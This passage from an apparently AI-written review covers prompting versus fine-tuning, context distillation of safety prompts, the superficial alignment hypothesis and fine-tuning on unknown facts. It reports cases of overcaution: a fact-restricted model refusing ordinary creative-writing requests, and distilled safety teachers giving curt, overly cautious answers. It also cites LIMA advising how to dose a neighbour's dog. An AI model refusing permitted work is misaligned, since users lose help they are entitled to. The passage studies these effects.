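Another remedy lets the model recall facts before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on such facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about them at length. On deductions that combine two facts, it did nearly as well as the same model with all the facts in its prompt. The reinforcement learning also helped with a second set of facts that it hadn't used, whereas adding written-out conclusions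 helped only with the facts they covered.

Pure reversals remained much harder. The model could propose a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matched, but it often made mistakes when checking. It scored well above chance but well below prompting.

### An artificial language and pairs of numbers

Ghosh and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on meaningless strings of digits or letters, generated by grammars they wrote. They used 18 base models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. They gave each model up to 1,024 example strings, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, as far as its context window allowed. They then tested whether the model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that the model always ranks the valid string higher.

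Fine-tuning beat prompting in most models. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Prompting also depended heavily on which symbols the strings used, and it did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining. Fine-tuning was much less affected.

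The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules after the model had learned it. Both methods did about equally well on the new strings, and both succeeded only when a single rule had changed. On MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar types of text. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that MNLI was in some models' pretraining data, and note that a new type of text may not make the task very different.

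In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared how the two methods learn as the number of examples grows. The model had to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line divided the classes, and its angle varied between versions of the task. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order under both methods, restarting fine-tuning from scratch for each number of examples.

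Accuracy rose at a similar rate and reached a similar level with both methods, but the errors differed. The prompted model tended to answer according to which of the two numbers was larger, a comparison familiar from pretraining, even when the true dividing line ran at another angle. It also relied too much on individual numbers from the examples. The fine-tuned model had a weaker tendency to compare the two numbers and was more confident in its answers.

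Fine-tuning also split the models' internal states in the middle layers into two opposite groups, one for each class, while the states under prompting kept more information about the particular numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that losing this detail could make fine-tuned models worse at related tasks, but they didn't test whether this loss causes the difference in behaviour.

Their most practical result for prompt writers is that when the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, the prompted model predicted whichever class came next in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. If a prompt alternated between helpful answers and refusals, the model might similarly refuse a harmless question because a refusal came next. Nobody tested this in these studies, but mixing the order is an easy precaution.

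### Why the results differ

The studies use "generalisation" to mean several things. Fine-tuning did better at handling a second question, prompting did better at reversing a fact, and the two tied at applying a grammar after one of its rules had changed. These results don't support a general ranking of the two methods on unfamiliar cases.

A formula from Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, helps to separate the cases. They measure how much a set of examples improves a model's prediction of an answer, whether the examples are in the prompt or in the weights:

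expected gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P ‖ p₀) − decoding loss

Q is the answer to predict, and Z is what the model retains from the examples. I(Q; Z) is the information Z contains about this particular answer. The KL term is the gap between the answers typical of the task, P, and the base model's predictions, p₀. The decoding loss is the extra loss from using Z imperfectly.

An example about renewable energy contains almost no information about a question on tax law. For chat, then, nearly all the gain comes from the KL term, that is, from correcting the base model's expectations about what follows a question. A few examples can make most of this correction by either method, which would explain why the two methods nearly tie on first answers. Chlon and Huang use the same term to explain why examples with random labels can still help with classification.

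In the celebrity test, by contrast, the answer depends on one particular sentence, so the information term matters most. A fine-tuned model may have stored that sentence and still be unable to use it in reverse, which appears in the formula as a large decoding loss.

The factual results matter for helpfulness when an assistant has to know something new. Suppose a shop's demonstrations name each product and then say that it has a five-year guarantee. Asking what guarantee a kettle has follows the order of the training text, but asking for every product with a five-year guarantee reverses it, and a fine-tuned assistant is more likely to get that question wrong. The shop would do better to put its product list in the prompt, even if it used fine-tuning to teach the assistant to be polite and concise.

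For tone, length and readiness to answer, the chat comparison is better evidence than any test of invented facts or grammars. But it is narrower, covering two models from 2024 and 80 test questions. It also provides little evidence about harmlessness, which Zhao and colleagues left to later work.

### What a million queries cost

When the two methods produce about equally good results, the choice between them may depend on how much computing power each needs. Ghosh and colleagues note that it is hard to give the two methods equal computing power, because fine-tuning needs a lot during training and prompting needs a lot during use. A rough calculation shows how the comparison depends on caching, or storing the model's processed version of the prompt for reuse.

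This example uses a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about the length of URIAL. Each query adds 500 tokens of question and answer. The unit of compute is the arithmetic for running one token through the model, about 14 billion operations.

Without caching, the model processes the 1,000 prompt tokens again for each query. Over a million queries, that comes to a billion tokens.

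With caching, the model processes the 1,000 prompt tokens once, but each new token still has to attend to all of them. In a model with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 4 × 32 × 4,096 × 1,000 = 0.5 billion operations, which adds nearly 4% to the computation per token. For a 500-token query, the extra computation is equivalent to processing about 19 more tokens, or 19 million over a million queries.

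Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 4,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each for 15 epochs, the number of epochs Zhao and colleagues used. That is 30 million tokens of training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because training also requires computing the gradient. The whole run therefore takes about as much computation as running the model on 90 million tokens.

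| Method | Extra cost over a million queries, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Prompt, no caching | 1,000 million |
| Prompt, cached | 19 million |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations | 90 million |

The extra compute used by prompting matches that of this training run after about 90,000 queries without caching, or nearly five million with it. Fine-tuning on only the 1,000 tokens in the prompt, for six epochs, would take as much compute as running the model on 18,000 tokens. Prompting would match that after 18 uncached queries or about 950 cached ones. For a model of this size, then, compute is seldom a strong reason to avoid fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

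Longer prompts shift the comparison in favor of fine-tuning. According to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), attention work grows as S² when the model reads a prompt of S tokens and as T(S + T) when it writes an answer of T tokens. In the example above, using a cached prompt of 10,000 tokens for a million queries would come to about 190 million, twice the figure for the training run. For developers who want to choose examples for each question, *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) recommends keeping a large fixed set of examples in the cache and adding a few relevant ones for each query. This reduced the compute needed to run the model by up to a factor of ten and performed at least as well as the best alternative method of choosing examples.

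*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) points out that hosted services often delete a prompt's cache after a short time or charge for keeping it, so an assistant with few users may have to reprocess the prompt for many of its queries. Fine-tuning requires storing and serving the altered weights and testing them before release. If the developer rewrites a demonstration, the fine-tuned model needs another training run, while the cached prompt needs one new pass over its 1,000 tokens.

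## Can the effect of a prompt be trained into the weights?

A developer can train a model to behave much the same without a prompt as with it, so that the prompt no longer has to be processed in every conversation. However, fine-tuning on the text of the prompt is not enough to achieve this.

### Training on a prompt and training as if it were there

A counting example from Askell and colleagues shows how prompting differs from fine-tuning. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't learn to start a text with 64, because the list starts with 1.

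Fine-tuning on a prompt C raises the probability of C itself. Prompting instead gives the probability of whatever text X comes after it, p(X | C). To make this second effect permanent, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to make the predictions it would have made after the prompt. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X; θ))

Here p₀ is the original model with its weights frozen, C is the fixed prompt, and X is text from a large collection. The model in training, p(X; θ), receives X without C. D_KL is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If C were the list of numbers, this loss would train the model to start its texts with 64, because p₀ predicts 64 after the list.

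Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house. With the prompt, the original model might start its reply with "I" with a probability of 0.7, "Sure" with 0.1 and something else with 0.2. Without the prompt, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence at this token is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.58

Context distillation moves all three probabilities towards those the model gives when prompted. A single SFT demonstration would contain only one opening, such as "I", and training on it would push that opening's probability towards 1.

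### Distilling the 14 conversations

Askell and colleagues applied the method to their prompt of 14 conversations. They put the prompt in front of each training text, ran their largest model on it, and saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at every position. Half of the texts came from general pretraining data, and the rest were Stack Exchange questions and answers, with the assistant's label before each answer. They then removed the prompt and trained models of every size to reproduce the saved probabilities, grouping all other tokens into a fifty-first category.

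This training required no newly written answers, because the models only predicted tokens in existing texts. But the smaller models learned to copy a prompted model with 52 billion weights, so their results also reflect that model's greater ability.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, but not all. Both had similarly low toxicity, especially at larger sizes. However, the toxicity test favoured both of them over the plain base model, because they received each text opening inside a request for a non-toxic completion, while the base model received only the opening.

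Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a small loss. Distillation did better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations, but its advantage shrank considerably when the researchers added a short prompt of two conversations after training. The counting example suggests that this happened because fine-tuning had taught the model that such conversations are common, and the short prompt indicated that one was under way.

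### Practising a task without its instructions

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned context distillation into a general way to teach tasks. The developer writes a teacher template with full instructions and examples, and a student template with little more than the question. The same model serves as both teacher and student. It answers practice questions using the teacher template, then is trained to give the same answers using the student template. In most of the experiments, the model also wrote the practice questions.

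| Task | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language tasks (overlap with reference answers) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Database queries, four examples | 0.3% | 22.1% | 27.7% |
| Database queries, eight examples | 0.3% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Eight-digit addition | 0% | 95% | 93% |

On the language tasks, the student kept about three-quarters of the improvement that the instructions gave the teacher, while processing one-eleventh as many tokens. On the database task, direct fine-tuning reached only 13.4% with the same four examples and 18.9% with eight. Distillation may have done better because the student practised on many new questions. Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Context Distillation*, found that fine-tuning did better than distillation, but they used small models, and many of their accuracies were close to chance.

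In the addition test, the teacher wrote out its working and the student trained only on the final answers. The student became slightly more accurate than the teacher, but it produced no working for a person to check.

The choice of practice questions also affects what the model learns. Snell and colleagues taught a model to do one of four tasks according to an index number in its prompt, then swapped the numbers and trained it again. When each task's practice questions used only that task's usual kind of text, the model often chose the task based on the text instead of the number. Given the wrong number, it still scored 61% on the task that the text suggested. Mixing the kinds of text reduced this to 16%. For the same reason, a developer who distils a safety prompt using only questions about weapons might teach the model to respond to the topic instead of the risk.

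### Safety policies that leave the prompt

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early use of this method for harmlessness. Meta put a short instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the model's safer answer, and fine-tuned the model on that answer without the instruction. Meta used scores from a safety reward model to decide, for each prompt, whether to train on the safer answer.

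OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) extends the idea to detailed policies and to models that reason before answering. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each training request, it puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

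Constitutional AI's training pairs leave out the principles behind the revised answers. Deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that refers to the policy, so the model learns to recall the policy as well as follow it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 a coded request for an untraceable payment method for a pornography site. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies it as a request for help with breaking the law, and refuses.

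But without the policy in its prompt, a model may reproduce it incompletely, and OpenAI has to retrain the model when the policy changes. The published safety results for o1 also reflect a later stage of reinforcement learning, so they do not show the effect of SFT alone.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) keeps both stages and mainly changes the reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used a version of the SFT stage as a baseline for its own method of teaching a specification to a model.

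### A prompted teacher for the model's own answers

None of the methods so far trains the student on text it wrote without the prompt, so its errors can compound when the prompt is absent. Several methods from 2026 adapt the remedy in Ross and colleagues' DAgger. The student answers without the prompt, and a prompted copy of the model acts as the expert that corrects those answers.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out the older and newer methods side by side. Let T be the teacher, S the student, x the request and y the answer. Both methods minimise the average over the tokens of y of

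D_KL(T(· | C, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Off-policy and on-policy distillation differ in which model generates y. In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates it with the prompt in context. In on-policy distillation, the student generates it without the prompt, and the teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation to learn from demonstrations. The teacher's prompt contains the question, a demonstrated answer, and an instruction to write its own answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems without demonstrations, and all of them when given a demonstration for each. The prompted model also stayed closer to its original behaviour than a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT, with a KL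 divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. Smaller changes in behaviour tend to cause less forgetting.

Self-distillation did well at teaching facts, where ordinary fine-tuning often does worse than prompting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on questions and answers about natural disasters from 2025, which the original model knew nothing about. After SFT, the models gave fully correct answers to 80% of both direct questions and questions that used the facts indirectly. After self-distillation, they did so for 89% and 98%, respectively.

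Self-distillation also preserved reasoning better than SFT. The medical demonstrations contained no written reasoning, and SFT on them lowered the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses. Self-distillation instead raised the model's accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses only slightly.

These gains take about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. They also depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

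A more serious limitation for base models is that how a model writes is hard to change with self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Turning a base model into an assistant may be a similarly large change, and their main experiments did not test it because they started with a finished assistant. Ordinary SFT may still be the better first step.

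### Distilling a safety prompt

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared the on-policy and off-policy methods on a system prompt for identifying harmful text, such as hate speech. These are the accuracies:

| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
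| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models did better than the prompted ones, perhaps because distillation also trained them on similar texts. The test measures how well a model labels harmful text, not whether it declines harmful requests.

In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, distilling the safety prompt on-policy left accuracy on medical questions about four points higher than distilling it off-policy. Ye and colleagues also found that keeping the teacher fixed works better than updating it along with the student. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the student reached 53.9% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a constantly updated one. Shenfeld and colleagues use a compromise, a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

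Erichson and Dong (2026) applied self-distillation to refusals in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They gave a frozen copy of a reasoning model a safety prompt and trained the unprompted model to match it. This balanced safety and reasoning better than off-policy self-distillation or distillation from an outside teacher, especially in small models. Most of the change came near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies. Demonstrations in a prompt likewise have most of their effect at the start of an answer.

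The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL because a safe model needs to avoid responses the teacher is unlikely to give, which may be unsafe, but does not need to cover every response the teacher might give.

A safety prompt can also make the teacher worse in ways that the student then copies. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with a safety constitution in its prompt gives short, cautious and much less varied responses. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that if the student has already started a harmful answer, the teacher's guidance breaks down later in the response. It also finds that the safety instructions change the teacher's style, so part of the training goes into stylistic changes unrelated to safety.

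Similar losses occur in reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation reduced mathematical performance by up to 40%. A teacher with rich information in its prompt expresses little uncertainty, and a student that learns to do the same does worse on unfamiliar problems, where doubting and revising an answer would help. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, retested two related methods and found that the reported gains did not consistently extend to new problems. There is therefore stronger evidence that self-distillation preserves a model's abilities than that it improves reasoning.

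### When the prompt comes back

A developer might distil a system prompt into a model's weights and then leave the prompt in place as a precaution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this after on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks. The tasks included identifying harmful text. In eight of the combinations, restoring the original prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

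The distillation loss measures only the student's behaviour without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift during training. Wang and colleagues added a second term to the loss that keeps the student's predictions with the prompt close to its predictions without it. This reduced how often adding the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 12 of the 14 cases. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points.

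### Copying the model's internal activity

A student model can match a prompted model's answers while computing them differently. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the internal activations of models after SFT with those of the same models given the same examples in their prompts. The activations differed most in the middle layers, which is further evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning.

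Their method, IA2, therefore trains the model to match activations before training it on answers. For each training question, the model first answers with the other examples in its prompt, and the researchers record the output of every attention layer at each token of the answer. They then give the model the same question and answer without the examples, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of activations. Finally, they train the model on the correct answers with ordinary SFT.

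These are the accuracies of Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples:

| Task | ICL | SFT | IA2, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| True-or-false questions | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.3% |
| Science questions | 37.5% | 35.0% | 40.8% |

IA2 also usually made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. On the sentiment task, the average gap between the two was 0.22 after SFT alone and 0.06 after IA2 and SFT.

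However, the trained model still did worse than the prompted one on three of the five tasks. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the small LoRA matrices they trained could not store all the information from the longer examples. Copying activations also copies the prompted model's mistakes, so they then train the model with SFT on correct answers.

Matching the prompted model's token probabilities, as context distillation does, may be enough for longer answers. On school mathematics, a small Llama model scored 36.1% with probability matching, 37.0% with activation matching while fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers, and 34.6% with the examples in the prompt. On the sentiment task, where the answer is a single token, a Llama base model scored 55.9% with probability matching, 66.9% with activation matching plus fine-tuning, and 77.0% with prompting. A program can check the answers to all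 of these tasks, so the results do not show whether matching activations would help transfer a prompt's tone or its way of declining a request.

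## How much of the assistant's behaviour was already in the base model?

Three examples in a prompt can make a base model answer politely and decline some harmful requests. These examples contain very little information about science, law or cooking, so the model must have learned most of what it puts in its answers during pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this observation in the superficial alignment hypothesis, which proposes that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning training as an assistant, teaches the model which formats to use with people.

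The evidence supports the hypothesis well for tone and format, but less well for reasoning. Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge that the model gained in pretraining.

### A thousand demonstrations

If alignment mostly teaches format, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the same helpful style.

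Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Google Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

LIMA's training set had no conversations with a second question, and in ten live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer conversations and trained again, it failed on one of 46 turns. They took this as further support for the hypothesis, since thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing. In tests with a smaller LLaMA model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the results, while filtering the answers for quality and style raised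 the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

The results for harmlessness were weaker. Thirteen of LIMA's training demonstrations declined all or part of a request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

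### Ranking a chat model's words

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model one token at a time. The chat model first answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. For each position in that answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, then check where the base model ranks the chat model's next token.

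Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the animal's size. Lower-ranked tokens often related to style, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember", or to safety, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They were concentrated near the beginning of answers, and soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was, on average, within the base model's top five. Two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models gave similar results.

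The test makes agreement easy because the base model never has to write the answer on its own. Once the text contains the first half of "Chihuahua", any competent language model will predict the second half.

A few different tokens can also change the rest of the answer. Suppose each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching. A base model writing alone would then reproduce the first ten tokens of the chat model's answer only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰), and the true figure is probably lower, since the early tokens agree least. After the first mismatch, the two models are continuing different texts. If a user asks for help with a burglary, the chat model may begin with "Sorry" and the base model with "Sure". The base model might then help with the burglary, even though every later token of the refusal could have been its first choice if its answer had begun with "Sorry".

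Lin and colleagues found that a base model without fine-tuning can often answer fluently if its response is started with the right words, such as "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the model already had the ability to answer. But counting the tokens on which the base and aligned models agree understates how much alignment changes behaviour, especially for refusals, because safety-related words are among the tokens that change.

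### Can a base model write a chat model's answers?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether chat models go beyond the range of answers their base models can give. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on controversial yes-or-no questions and on open-ended questions from LIMA.

Lake and colleagues first checked whether alignment removes useful answers, since a chat model's answers to the same question vary less than a base model's. For each answer by Llama 2 Chat, they drew five from the base model and had GPT-4 judge whether the chat answer covered the same information. Base answers with information that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. They use the term Overton pluralism for a single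 answer that sets out a range of reasonable views, which the base model would spread over several answers.

They then tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems they share, divided by the number of different stems across both. Two answers by Llama 2 Chat to the same LIMA question scored 0.34 on average. With the most informative prompt, the closest of five base-model answers scored 0.33 against the chat model's. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers scored 0.36 against each other, and the closest base-model answer scored 0.31.

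Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour but does not extend it. However, their most informative prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can turn an outline into an answer much like the chat model's, but not that it would have chosen the same points. Prompts without the summary produced less similar answers. The comparison is also between the best of five attempts and an average, and it covers neither reasoning nor models with more than 7 billion weights.

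### Style levels off before reasoning does

People's preferences can hide differences in ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They tested both models on new mathematics problems and had GPT-4o choose the better response.

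| Training examples | Correct answers | GPT-4o preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| School mathematics | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the problems wrong, although it preferred the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts. LIMA's original evaluation relied on preferences of this kind, so it could have missed large gaps in reasoning.

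Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the fine-tuned models' mistakes. Errors of format had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew to several thousand. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The curve must flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but within their experiments more data kept helping.

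Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their results rule out the idea that a few examples are enough for every task, but don't show where the reasoning ability comes from, because the additional examples may teach the model to use an existing ability more reliably. They allow for this possibility.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggests that developers can leave much of the reasoning to be taught after SFT, by reinforcement learning. A small amount of SFT that taught only the form of an answer prepared a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model well enough for reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

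### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses the word for what a base model can do after only its final output layer has been trained. By this definition, a large part of alignment is superficial, but the parts involving reasoning and the use of context are not.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to single out the output layer. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model by any method:

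C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses the weights θ and scores at least δ on task T

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or LoRA matrices, all compressed, and its length is measured in bits. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks would require a very long program without the pretrained weights but only a short one with them.

An early checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, from before midtraining, solved fewer than 30% of school mathematics problems without adaptation. Adapting it with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised this to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little more. The first large gain therefore takes very little information, though the last few points may take a great deal, which fits the results of Raghavendra and colleagues.

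Official post-training greatly reduced the size of the program needed to reach high performance. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included training material for the same test.

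These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The definition also leaves out part of Zhou and colleagues' claim. A 545-byte program might teach a format or bring out a real skill, and its length doesn't show which. The results therefore support the idea that pretraining supplies most of the information, but not the idea that alignment teaches only style.

### Copying a stronger model

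If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, training on a stronger model's answers should transfer its manner more easily than its competence. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

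The models had certainly picked up the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself contained a list 83% of the time. But when a user asked how two reinforcement-learning methods differ, the imitation model wrote a confident overview, a tidy list and a summary, all of it wrong. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on the broad set of conversations made the models worse:

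| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow set closed more than half of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, so imitation can make a model better at the task it covers. Using a larger base model also helped much more than adding more broad data.

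Learning a style can make a model less harmful. The imitation models wrote less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does.

Gudibande and colleagues thought broad imitation would require far larger and more varied datasets. Developers have since built such datasets, including Olmo 3's, largely from other models' answers. The 2023 finding is therefore a warning about small, general chat datasets, not a limit on everything developers can teach with another model's answers.

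### Demonstrations with facts the model lacks

A human expert or a stronger model may write a demonstration containing facts that the base model did not learn in pretraining. Training on that demonstration raises the probability of claims for which the model has no basis, and the model might learn to make up claims more generally.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with a Google base model, PaLM 2-S. They put each factual question to it with ten different sets of examples and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did so, its accuracy on separate test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

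test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Stopping training early therefore avoids most of the harm.

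In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on invented facts. After learning about places with realistic names, such as a town in Greece called Bergadena, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Training on facts about random codes instead of names caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. If the model had just learned to guess, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar stored facts.

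Penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The method also worked on 15,000 Alpaca demonstrations. Ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy there by 7.4 points from its peak, while the penalised version lost only 1.7 points, with no drop in the quality of its answers.

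Guessing does seem to matter in longer answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split human-written demonstrations into separate claims and tested which ones a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model could recall. They then made three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed in the share of known claims. The fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people:

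| Known claims in training | Share of claims with support | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but the model trained only on known claims declined far more often than the others. When half the claims were unknown, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The more accurate model also gave people less information. A similar model refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, most of them for creative writing. A developer who wants fewer invented facts may therefore have to accept a less helpful assistant.

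Both effects are a problem for a strong version of the hypothesis. As the hypothesis implies, fine-tuning on facts is a poor way to add knowledge. But if it can make a model lose facts about Milan, it does more than select a format.

### Chatbots and stories about AI in the pretraining text

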